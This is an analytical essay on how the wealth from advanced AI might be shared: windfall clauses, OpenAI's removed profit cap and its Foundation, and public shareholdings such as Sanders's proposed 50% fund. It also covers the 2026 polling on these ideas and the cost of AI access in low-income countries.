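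Under Bova and colleagues' equations, a leader that has pledged the whole prize can gain by withdrawing after learning who is ahead, although they conclude that firms would rarely want to. Suppose d is 0.4, so the pledge leaves the leader with a payoff of 0.6. A leader with a narrow lead, whose safety would be 0.5 without the clause, does better by staying. One whose safety would be 0.8 without the clause does better by leaving, although it would accept a new pledge of about 29%, enough to make the race completely safe. In the main example, the lead is wide enough for the leader to gain by withdrawing in 72% of races. In 56% of races, the leader would take full precautions without any clause, so even a small pledge only costs it money.

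The temptation to leave is therefore strongest when one firm is far ahead, which is when people worried about an AI monopoly would most need the clause to hold. The model also assumes that there is a single winner and that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one holdout can block it. Most importantly, it assumes that the winner pays. The promise to pay makes the race safer, but a firm that has already won would rather keep the money. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that such a firm might even be able to disrupt legal proceedings.

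### How a signed clause can fail to pay

A firm might try to move its profits out of the clause's reach. Using group accounts covers transfers between subsidiaries, and O'Keefe and colleagues also address the sale of a model to a company that hasn't signed. If a model will earn profits worth $3 trillion today and the clause will take two thirds of them, shareholders lose from any sale below $3 trillion, because the sale price counts as profit and the clause takes its share of that too. This protection wouldn't apply if the company put its model into a new firm and gave the shares to its existing shareholders, because there would be no sale price. A drafter should make the obligation follow the model to any new owner, and recipients should watch for models, key staff or large licence fees leaving the group.

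Reinvestment is harder to police because it may be honest. A company that earned $300 billion before research costs and spent $200 billion on training its next model would report $100 billion in profit and owe nothing. Recipients would wait while the company used the money to extend its lead, and would see its revenue and computing spending rise each year with little reported profit. O'Keefe and colleagues want firms to be able to reinvest prudently without a penalty, and leave the accounting rules for later work. They find it promising to base payments instead on the company's market value, which reflects the profits investors expect and which managers can't easily push down without angering shareholders. But a firm could then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

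Profits can also be spread across too many firms for any one to reach the threshold. Eight AI firms that each earned $120 billion would together make $960 billion and owe nothing, while a single firm with the same total would owe about $8.4 billion. This may be acceptable if the only aim is to deal with one dominant firm, and O'Keefe and colleagues say that other outcomes need other policies. But a public that expected a dividend from AI would receive nothing despite the industry's large profits.

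They agree that a tax has advantages. It comes from elected governments, firms may comply with it more reliably, and a legislature can change its rates. Their main argument for the clause is that a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it, whereas a contract can send money anywhere. The clause can also begin without a political majority. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in an earlier, shorter paper, suggest releasing firms from the obligation if the clause and taxes together become too heavy a burden. A tax is probably the better tool for a country that is home to a leading AI firm, while the clause has more to offer countries with no such firm to tax.

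A clear obligation to share profits does little if nobody will collect the money. The Belgian mining company Union Minière made huge profits from uranium while the atomic bomb was in development. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government of the Congo a cheque for social welfare worth at least $22 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits. O'Keefe and colleagues cite this as a precedent for sharing a windfall, but it also shows the risk of choosing a recipient with close ties to the payer. Warning signs in a draft clause include that the company appoints the recipient's board, that it can amend the terms alone, and that no outsider can sue. The remedies O'Keefe and colleagues propose include using courts with wide reach, making the firm pay the recipient's legal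 fees, and giving the recipient access to any AI that would give the firm an advantage in the lawsuit.

A windfall clause might be legally binding and still drive investors to competitors that haven't signed one. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this a valid concern and suggest paying the distributor in non-voting shares. The company could then sell new investors preferred shares, which would give them a claim on the windfall ahead of the distributor's. That would make it easier to raise money but leave less for the public. Investors who still object may fund the company only if it drops its promise. The company might then adopt a new legal form that leaves the promise out.

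### OpenAI's cap on investor returns

OpenAI's own profit-sharing promise ended this way. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, that could raise billions of dollars for computing and staff while the original nonprofit kept control (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, and everything above it would belong to the nonprofit. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated the limit with each investor and expected to set lower ones in later rounds.

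The cap measured each investor's return, whereas a windfall clause measures the company's profit against world output. The cap was also much more generous at the top, since the nonprofit would get all of the excess instead of 20% or 50%. But OpenAI said in the same announcement that it "may update our implementation as the world changes", so it kept control of the terms of its own promise.

Press reports in 2023 said that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, but OpenAI hadn't acknowledged the change, according to the post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the original investment would double in about four years and exceed 600 times the investment after ten.

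In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan that would keep the nonprofit but, Fortune (2024) reported, end its control of the business. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the company decided to leave the nonprofit in control, but it went ahead with removing the cap. In a letter to employees published by OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one AI effort might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most work at least as well as people).

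The explanation is a better reason to simplify the old structure than to abandon its purpose. A cap of 100 times rarely takes anything from investors if many companies compete and none earns an enormous return. The public would lose most from the cap's removal if one company did come to dominate. Altman's letter also gave a more practical reason, that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars to serve its users and might eventually need trillions. Investors had already made tens of billions of dollars conditional on a restructuring. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) reported that a funding round led by SoftBank required one by the end of 2025, and that an earlier round required one within two years.

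According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has held ordinary shares in the business, now called OpenAI Group, since October 2025. At the closing, its stake was 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

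To see how the exchange changed the nonprofit's prospects, suppose the old caps together had entitled investors and employees to the first $1 trillion of the company's value. OpenAI hasn't published the real total, and the comparison leaves out the warrant for simplicity.

| Total value to divide | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
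| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $0.78 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The deal made the Foundation wealthier in ordinary outcomes, but the Foundation gave up most of its claim on an extraordinary one. This may suit a charity that wants to fund medical research soon, but it is the reverse of a windfall clause, under which a company owes little until its profits become extreme. The warrant restores part of the lost claim, though OpenAI describes the additional equity only as "significant". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that, before the deal closed, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares.

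### What the Foundation has and what it can do

At the end of 2025 the Foundation held a stake worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. Its spending has since grown. In December 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million.

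*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health research and protection against AI risks, but gave no deadline. Most of the Foundation's wealth is on paper, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* also notes. The Foundation can hardly fund itself from dividends while OpenAI Group is losing money, and if it sells shares, it gives up part of its claim on the company's later success. A fall in the share price would immediately shrink its resources. Recipients who need a dependable income would do better with a schedule of cash payments than with a percentage of a company's value.

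The Foundation has far more control than a distributor under a windfall clause would. O'Keefe and colleagues would give the distributor non-voting shares, and they acknowledge that their clause spreads the profits of advanced AI but not control of it. The Foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. Its safety and security committee oversees the whole company's practices. The *November update* from the campaign group Not For Private Gain adds that the Foundation can halt the release of a model. On paper, then, a charity with a duty to humanity decides what happens to some of the world's most capable models.

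In practice, mostly the same people sit on both boards. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sit on the board of OpenAI Group under the structure announced in October 2025. The exception is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the Group's meetings without a vote. OpenAI said that within a year a second director would also serve only on the Foundation's board. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of nonprofits that monitors OpenAI, has asked whether the Foundation is "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance. But if the company wanted to release a model that the Foundation ought to stop, most of the Foundation's directors would already have considered the release as directors of the company.

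The same overlap of interests made the 2019 cap easy to remove. The right to the excess profits belonged to a nonprofit within OpenAI's structure, and no outside recipient had a contract requiring its consent to the change. The two attorneys general had legal authority over the nonprofit, and OpenAI credits its talks with them for the decision to leave the nonprofit in control. A firm that wanted its profit share to survive a change of investors or legal form could give the claim to an independent distributor from the start, with the right to sue and to veto any amendment.

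## Public shareholdings in AI companies: dividends, votes and board seats

A government can also take a share of AI wealth by owning part of the companies. It then has the same property rights as other investors, and the public gains when a company's value rises, even in years without profit. Shares can carry votes, which a windfall clause doesn't provide. In 2026 American politicians and companies proposed plans ranging from a gift of a few shares to a law giving the public half the votes at every large AI company.

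### Reading the terms of a stake

The size of a public stake is a poor guide to how much the public would get. Like the OpenAI Foundation, a public fund with shares in a loss-making company can expect few dividends, and may have to sell shares or borrow against them to raise cash. Its percentage stake also shrinks when the company issues shares to others. If a fund owns 5 of 100 shares and the company sells 25 new ones to investors, the fund's stake falls to 4%. The company receives money from the sale, so the fund's shares haven't necessarily lost value, but the fund will get a smaller part of any later windfall.

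An investor's share of the votes can differ from its share of the company's value, because companies can issue classes of shares with different numbers of votes. Suppose founders hold 20 shares with ten votes each, and investors hold 80 shares with one vote each. A fund that acquires 20 of the investors' shares owns 20% of the company but has only 7% of the votes. The founders, whose shares are worth about the same, have 71%.

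Even shareholders with full voting rights make only a few decisions, such as electing directors and approving mergers or changes to the company's charter. Managers and the board decide when to release a model, what to charge for it and which customers to refuse. A public owner who wants a say in those decisions needs seats on the board, where directors can see plans before the company carries them out. Without a seat, the owner may receive the annual accounts but learn nothing about a model's safety tests, unless its contract with the company grants a right to that information.

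Who exercises the shareholder rights also matters, because a president, an independent commission and a hired manager with orders to maximise returns would vote the same shares differently. The terms should name that person or body, and state who can dismiss them and who may sell the shares.

### What OpenAI has offered

In its April 2026 paper on industrial policy, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. In the passage Gardels quotes, the fund could invest in AI companies and the wider set of firms that adopt AI, and pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out where the starting money would come from. A diversified fund would protect citizens against the failure of any one AI company, but would probably have few votes in each company.

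Altman had earlier suggested a more definite source of money, which Gardels also quotes. Companies above a certain valuation would pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares. A company worth $852 billion would hand over $21.3 billion of shares in the first year, whether or not it made a profit. If companies paid with new shares and the fund kept them all, its part of each company after n years would be

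1 − 0.975ⁿ

The public's stake would be about 5% after two years, 22% after ten and half after 28. A levy that looks small can therefore give the public a controlling stake within a generation, if the shares carry votes and the fund doesn't sell them.

OpenAI's offer to Washington was smaller. Altman had pitched government ownership privately to officials since early 2025, according to Nolan's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026), and President Trump raised the idea with reporters in June 2026. Industry sources then expected a donation of 1% to 5%. In July the Financial Times reported early talks about 5%. Under the plan, other leading American AI companies would also give 5% of their shares to a government vehicle modelled on Alaska's oil fund, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). OpenAI's 5% would be worth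 $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. Congress would probably have to approve the arrangement.

Published accounts of the offer leave unclear whether the shares would carry votes. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, told Nolan in June that nobody had decided whether the fund would hold its shares passively or who would sit on its board. The fund was still a proposal in late August, when Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, asked whether it would mainly protect the companies. Until published terms include votes, citizens would be wise to value the offer only for the money they might receive.

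Anthropic has proposed national wealth funds "with stakes in A.I.", and Sanders has quoted the proposal as support for his own plan. But favouring such funds in general doesn't commit Anthropic to giving up its own shares, let alone half of them. In June the Financial Times reported that Trump's announcement had surprised Anthropic, and a person close to the company said that it wasn't discussing equity with the administration.

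### Intel and U.S. Steel: money without a say, and a say without money

The US government already owns about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, a stake it acquired in 2025 for $8.9 billion. Intel described the stake as passive when it announced the deal. The government got no board seat or special rights to information, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on matters that need shareholder approval, with limited exceptions. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories.

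A promise to vote with the board leaves the public with less influence than having no votes, because it makes managers harder to overrule. If every share votes, other shareholders need about 56% of the votes the government doesn't hold to pass a resolution that Intel's board opposes. When a public stake comes with votes, a negotiator should therefore ask whether the public may cast them against management.

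The government can still influence Intel in other ways. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly called on Intel's chief executive to resign. A president can use contracts, tariffs and export licences to put pressure on a company even if the government has no board seat, so a passive stake won't necessarily keep politics out of the business.

The U.S. government took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* cites this as the start of a run of public stakes in more than a dozen companies. The share pays no dividend, but it lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. A similar share in an AI company could require public consent before the company withdrew a service from hospitals or sold its most advanced model to a foreign buyer. It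 would pay households nothing, but it could limit exclusive control more than a large holding of non-voting stock.

Federal stakes also lack a rule about who benefits. The administration has made 30 such investments since January 2025, worth a total of $27 billion, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026). Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds, notes that the income goes back to the government with no specific use defined in advance. Unless Congress made a different rule for AI shares, the government could spend their income on anything, and workers who lost their jobs to AI would have no claim on it.

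### Selling shares to the whole world

The American plans would do nothing for someone in Kenya or Indonesia. Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) tries to include other countries. Companies would develop very advanced AI under the rules of their host government, and people, funds and states around the world could buy shares in them. Bostrom compares this with alternatives such as a secret national project or an international laboratory. Ordinary companies have the advantage of already existing and working under familiar law, which matters if there is too little time to negotiate a treaty.

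Foreign ownership might also make a race less bitter, because a state with a large holding in the leading company would gain something if that company won. But a state that buys its shares, rather than being given them, pays a price that already reflects the profits other investors expect, so it comes out ahead only if the company does better than that. For a country whose workers might lose their jobs to AI, buying shares is more like insurance, since the shares should be worth most if those jobs disappear.

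Poor countries can't afford much of this insurance. A government that invested $1 billion in a company worth $852 billion would own 0.12% of it. Even a large foreign investor would depend on the host government, which could restrict the company's sales, tax its dividends or seize the shares. Open investment therefore spreads the gains among those who can pay, while most of the control stays with the managers, the largest voting shareholders and the host state. Rich countries or the companies could spread the gains further by giving shares to people who can't buy them.

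### The 50% holding in Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, is far more demanding. It would tax large AI companies in shares rather than cash. It covers any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or models that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. This includes chipmakers and makers of industrial robots as well as developers such as OpenAI.

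After paying the tax, the company must have half of its shares in public hands. It has to issue new shares for this, so it can't simply buy some back from investors and pass them on. To give the public a fraction f of a company that has N shares, it must issue

N × f / (1 − f)

To give the public a 5% stake, a company with 100 shares would issue about 5.3 more. For a 50% stake, it would have to issue another 100, doubling the total. This would halve each existing share's claim on the company, so an investor who owned 10% would then own 5%.

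The fund would receive half of every class of shares. In the example with founders' ten-vote shares, the company would have to issue the fund 20 new ten-vote shares and 80 new one-vote shares, giving it half the votes as well as half the value. Without this rule, a company could pay the whole tax in shares with few or no votes.

Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, calls this a one-time tax. Under the bill's text, however, the company owes the fund another share for every one it later issues, including those it gives to employees. This keeps the public's part at 50%, but it also makes raising money expensive for the existing private owners. Suppose a company worth $852 billion, already half public, raises $100 billion by selling shares at a fair price:

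| Owner | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Public fund | $426 billion | $476 billion |
| Existing private owners | $426 billion | $376 billion |
| New investors | – | $100 billion |

Half the money raised has in effect passed from the existing private owners to the fund. Those owners would have a strong reason to borrow instead, which raises the risk of bankruptcy if the AI boom ends. The bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing company.

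A company with AI and other businesses would also have to separate them within 90 days, so that the public receives half of the AI business rather than half of the whole company. The separated AI company couldn't share directors with a company outside AI, enter joint ventures with one, or be "held by" a business of another kind. Read literally, "held by" might also force Microsoft to give up its 27% of OpenAI. If that isn't the intention, the drafters should state how large a holding counts.

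### Seven commissioners and their directors

A new body within the Treasury, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House. One member would have to represent labour and another public safety or national security. Three others would need experience in managing public funds, in AI and in privacy respectively.

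*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the lists as bipartisan. However, up to four commissioners, a majority, could belong to the same party. If one party held the presidency and both chambers, its leaders would write every list, consulting a committee's senior minority member about five of the seats. Commissioners would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They couldn't own shares in AI companies, or take a job at one for five years after leaving.

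The commission would have five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. High returns are not among them, though the size of citizens' payments would depend on the value of the shares. Supporters of dependable dividends and supporters of slower, safer AI could both cite these goals, and the bill does not rank the goals for cases where they conflict.

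The commission would also have to put as many representatives on each company's board as the fund's shares allow. Sanders promised the government "equal representation" in his article, but half the votes could bring more than half the seats. At companies where the candidates with the most votes win, other shareholders could defeat the fund's candidates only if nearly all of them voted together, and many never vote. The fund might therefore control the whole board, though it would still need some votes from other shareholders to approve a merger. OpenAI may be an exception, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints all its directors. If that right belongs to a class of shares, the fund would receive half of the class, but if it comes from some other rule, the fund might get no seats.

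The representatives would have different duties from ordinary directors, who must serve the company and its shareholders. Under the bill, a representative could pursue the commission's goals even against the company's financial interest, and nobody could sue over it. Suppose a model passes the legally required safety tests and releasing it now would earn the company $5 billion. The representatives could vote to wait six months for further tests, and the other shareholders would have no legal complaint. An ordinary director can also argue for caution, but usually has to explain why it is good for the company. The protection also covers decisions of the whole board made under these rules.

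This is the only design that clearly gives outsiders power over the decisions that make up exclusive control, but another clause might forbid the most valuable use of that power. A public shareholder in every leading company could calm a race by having them all delay a dangerous kind of model together. However, the commission may not use its votes at competing companies in a way that coordinates their competitive conduct, or "has the effect of coordinating" it. Release dates are part of how AI companies compete, so the companies could argue that a joint delay breaks this rule. If the commission delayed only one company's model, a rival would take the lead.

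American Action Forum, a policy institute that opposes the bill, fears the opposite result. The representatives would bring the same agenda to every boardroom, so they might coordinate the industry without agreeing to do so, and it isn't clear how anyone could enforce the ban. American law generally bars a person from serving as a director of two competing companies to prevent such coordination. Both problems come from using one owner's votes to regulate competing companies. Congress could fix the first by exempting published safety measures that apply equally to all the companies, while keeping the ban for prices, customers and wages. It could also impose such measures by law, without owning any shares.

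The bill would make it easier for outsiders to judge the commission by requiring it to publish its votes at least every quarter and to report each year on the main positions its people took on company boards, without revealing confidential business information. That exception might cover most decisions about unreleased models.

| Design | Size | Votes | Board seats | Who holds the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
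| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Not fixed | Not settled | Not settled | A public fund |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% | Not settled | Not settled | A government vehicle |
| Altman's levy | 2.5% of market value a year | Not settled | Not settled | A public fund |
| Intel stake | About 10% | With the board, with limited exceptions | None | The US government |
| Open Global Investment | Whatever each investor buys | Depends on the share class | Depends on the size of the holding | Investors worldwide |
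| Sanders's bill | 50% of every class | Half of all votes | As many as the votes can win | A seven-member commission |

### What each American would receive

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, and that a 5% yearly payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. That payout would total $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million people, which is close to what Alaska's oil fund paid each resident in 2025. A 5% payout from other stakes would be much smaller.

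| Public holding | Value | Yearly payment per person at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $6 |
| 50% of OpenAI | $426 billion | $62 |
| 5% of every company in Sanders's estimate | $0.7 trillion | $102 |
| 50% of every company in Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $1,020 |

A 50% stake in OpenAI would make up only 6% of the $7 trillion. Most of the rest presumably comes from companies such as chipmakers and cloud providers, which have far larger profits. Exempting those companies to make the bill easier to pass would also remove most of the dividend.

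The source of the cash is less clear. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs, but the fund would start with shares and no money, and payments could not force it to sell those shares. If the cash had to come from dividends, the companies would need to pay out $700 billion a year, half of it to private shareholders. That is well over twice Nvidia's annual profit at its latest quarterly rate, and OpenAI has no profits to distribute. The fund could choose to sell shares instead, but each sale would reduce the public's votes.

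The bill also doesn't guarantee anyone a cheque. Congress would have to vote to spend the money, and could use it for health care, education, housing or the environment as well as for direct payments. The $350 billion could pay everyone $1,020, but any of it spent on those services would reduce the payments.

Sanders's office adds that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not. Taxpayers wouldn't have bought the shares, but the public would own half of the lost value. A 50% fall in share prices would eventually cut the payment to about $510, which families who had come to rely on the money would feel as a loss.

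### A regulator with shares to protect

A government that owns part of an AI company has a financial reason to regulate it less strictly. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises this conflict over OpenAI's offer. If a new safety rule delayed a model and cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a public fund with a 5% stake would lose $4.3 billion and one with 50% would lose $43 billion. NBC Palm Springs reported that while the talks were under way, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, so OpenAI was offering shares to the same administration that was deciding how widely it could sell its product.

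A 5% stake would add little to the government's financial interest in a company's profits, which it already taxes at 21%, but it could give officials a reason to favor that company over its rivals. The federal tax gives them no such reason because it applies to every company. If the government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would gain whenever a ruling moved customers from Anthropic to OpenAI. Equal stakes in all the leading companies would reduce this incentive, and a fund spread across the whole stock market would reduce it further.

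Equal stakes wouldn't stop the government from going easy on the industry as a whole. Voters could add to the pressure to do so once the payments became large. A family of four would receive about $4,080 a year from Sanders's fund, and might vote against a politician whose safety law reduced that payment. If the dividend were $6 a person, hardly anyone would notice a cut. A larger dividend does more to address the worry about income, but makes it harder to keep the regulator independent.

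The usual remedy is to have one body hold the shares and another regulate, with separate staff and budgets. Sanders's bill partly does this by giving the shares to a commission whose members may not own AI stocks. But the commission would be part of the Treasury, and the president who appoints its members also oversees export controls and appoints other regulators. Giving the regulator its own funding would help, as would setting the dividend by a formula that changes slowly, so that one decision about one model can't visibly shrink next year's cheques.

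### Political control and lost investment

American Action Forum objects more broadly that politicians would run the companies for political ends. A supplier might win a contract through its friends in the White House rather than the quality of its product. Directors who don't represent the government might change their votes for fear of retaliation, and a company with officials on its board could use them to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors.

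Sanders starts from the opposite fear, that a handful of billionaires will decide the future of AI with almost no democratic input. His article describes the public's votes as a way to block decisions that harm people and push for better ones. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks private control is neutral, but the bill moves power to Washington without dividing it much. People who worry that one owner might gain political or military power should also worry about a president's allies sitting on the boards of all the leading AI companies. The bill could make matters worse for other countries, because the company they depend on would have closer ties to the government that can cut them off.

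Investors who expect to lose half their holding will pay less for shares in the next AI start-up, and the tax on new shares would continue to discourage fundraising after the initial transfer. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, lists this effect on investment among the counterarguments, along with objections based on property rights. Opponents would probably call the transfer a seizure of property without compensation, while the bill presents it as an excise tax. Both problems would be smaller with a voluntary 5% donation by companies.

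How much lost investment matters depends on whether AI companies are investing too little or too much. Someone who fears a dangerous race might welcome a tax that slows the building of data centres. But the bill's tax is a poorly targeted way to slow the risky part of the industry, because it falls on companies that make hospital robots as well as those that train frontier models.

Sanders argues that the public has already earned its half. Companies trained their models on books, songs, code and conversations that millions of people produced, mostly without permission or compensation. This is a good argument for paying the public something, but it doesn't justify 50% in particular. It also applies equally to people outside the United States. The bill attributes AI's value to the "collective intelligence" of humanity, but its fund would serve only people in America, so a Brazilian novelist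 whose work helped to train a model would receive nothing.

### A stake as insurance for the companies

Nolan observes that a small donation before OpenAI sells shares to the public would cost the company relatively little and earn it considerable political goodwill. Zuckerman makes a similar point about protection from regulation and Chinese competition, while the leading companies are struggling to make a profit. A government that owns part of a company and has promised citizens a dividend from it may be slower to let it fail.

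OpenAI's investors might accept the offer even if they cared nothing for the public. Giving away 5% of the company would cost them 5% of its value, while a law like Sanders's would cost them 50%. If the gift lowered the chance of such a law by ten percentage points, say from 15% to 5%, it would pay for itself. It might also prevent rules on testing or prices that could cost the company more than the shares were worth.

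A self-interested gift can still benefit the public, as long as the public doesn't give up its power to regulate in return. The agreement could state that the company gets no exemption from present or future laws and no promise of government contracts for giving the shares. It could also copy the ban on bailouts from Sanders's bill. If a company withdrew its offer once these terms were in the draft, that would be good evidence that it had hoped for exemptions, contracts or a bailout.

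### The poll in which 69% backed a transfer

Many Americans would apparently go much further than OpenAI. The survey company Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, 2026. Verasight named no outside client. Half the respondents read that "a Senator" had proposed requiring AI companies to "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and 69% of them supported the proposal (21% strongly and 48% somewhat). The other half read the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64% were in favour.

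Each version went to about 845 people, so the overall difference of five points could be due to chance. The name seems to have mattered more to Republicans, whose support was 59% without it and 48% with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Among Democrats, 82% supported the version without a name.

The question's wording probably increased support. "Owned by the American public" sounds friendlier than "run by political appointees", and the question left out the votes, the board seats and the effect on existing shareholders, who include people saving for retirement. Respondents also had to choose between support and opposition. Another question in the survey, on whether the government or AI companies should have the final say in safety disputes, let people answer that they weren't sure, and 35% did. The 69% figure is better evidence of a general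 wish to share in AI wealth than of support for Sanders's bill.

JUST Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports similar support for a milder idea, the principle alone, without tying it to half the stock. In an earlier Verasight survey in June, people could tick any AI policies they wanted from a list. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) found that a tax to pay for a dividend was the most popular choice, but only 39.9% ticked it. This doesn't contradict the 69%, because people often tick fewer items on a list than they would approve one at a time, but it suggests that the idea wasn't a priority for many respondents.

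The June survey also found more support for direct controls than for ownership. Of those surveyed, 81% wanted the federal government to have authority to block the release of a risky AI system, and 89% wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before deployment. Congress could enact both measures without acquiring any shares. If Sanders's bill does not become law before the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, a supporter will have to reintroduce it.

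## Sharing services and results without handing over the model

Dividends from a public stake would give people money to spend on AI or anything else. An owner can also share the model's work directly, by letting people use the model as a service or by running it privately and publishing the results.

### What a subscription costs where incomes are low

Free tiers already reach a great many people. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026), a paper written for G20 ministers, reports that about one in six internet users worldwide turn to ChatGPT every week. But free use usually comes with limits. Dennis and colleagues note that in January 2025 Google let developers call its Gemini 1.5 Pro model for free, but only 50 times a day. That limit is high enough for a student but far too low for a clinic that sees 200 patients a day.

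Beyond the free tier, the price depends on the product and hardly at all on the customer's income. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere in January 2025, while average yearly income in low-income countries was $1,145 or less. A year's subscription therefore took at least this share of an average income:

12 × $20 / $1,145 = 21%

The UN's Broadband Commission counts basic internet service as affordable when it costs less than 2% of average income. Even in the richest of these countries, the subscription would have had to cost $1.91 a month to meet that standard, a discount of about 90%. Businesses that paid by use faced a similar gap. Sending a million tokens (short pieces of text) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and getting a million back cost about $18, which was 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices per token have been falling quickly, but OpenAI points out that teams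 of AI agents may use more tokens because they plan, criticise and retry their work.

Companies such as Netflix and Microsoft charge less in poorer countries because doing so is profitable. Dennis and colleagues found no leading AI developer that set its prices this way in early 2025. OpenAI moved closer that August, when it launched ChatGPT Go in India for 399 rupees a month, less than $5. But Go is a smaller plan with lower limits rather than the same product at a lower price. Deep discounts are also hard to sustain. Customers in rich countries can disguise their location to pay the lower price, and a company that loses money on each user may end the discount when its investors no longer accept the losses.

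Governments or donors could pay the difference, as they do for vaccines. The amounts so far are tiny. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million in financing for foreign buyers of American AI. Export finance usually consists of loans and guarantees, so a recipient should check whether an offered "subsidy" has to be repaid, and where it can be spent. A grant that works only with one company's model wins customers for that company. A school could switch providers if it had a voucher that any of them accepted.

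A government can also negotiate access for a group of people. In February 2025, OpenAI and Estonia announced a plan to give the country's secondary school students a version of ChatGPT made for education. A ministry buying for thousands of students can bargain over privacy and price in a way no single family could. Its bargaining position weakens once teachers have built lessons around the product, so the renewal price deserves as much attention as the initial price.

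### A right to AI, or a slice of its computing

OpenAI's April 2026 paper on industrial policy, *The Participation Economy*, went further and proposed a "right to AI". The company asks governments to treat access to advanced AI as economic infrastructure, so that schools, researchers and small firms can get capable models and enough computing to use them. In many countries a regulator can order a power company to connect a house and can limit the bill, but no regulator has that authority over a frontier model. OpenAI doesn't propose letting anyone sue for access either. A legislature that wanted an enforceable right to AI would have to say which models it covers, how much use it includes, who pays, and when an owner may refuse.

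Equal access wouldn't produce equal gains either. OpenAI compared its business customers in June 2026 and found that the top tenth by usage generated 8.3 times as much text per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. It attributes the gap partly to training, tools and redesigned work. A ministry that spends its whole budget on accounts may therefore benefit less than one that buys fewer accounts and teaches people to use them.

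Altman suggested another form of entitlement on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024. Under "universal basic compute", everyone would receive a slice of the computing power behind a future model such as GPT-7. People could use their slice, sell it, or donate it, for instance to cancer research. Because it could be sold, the slice, unlike a subscription, would be worth something even to people who had no use for a chatbot.

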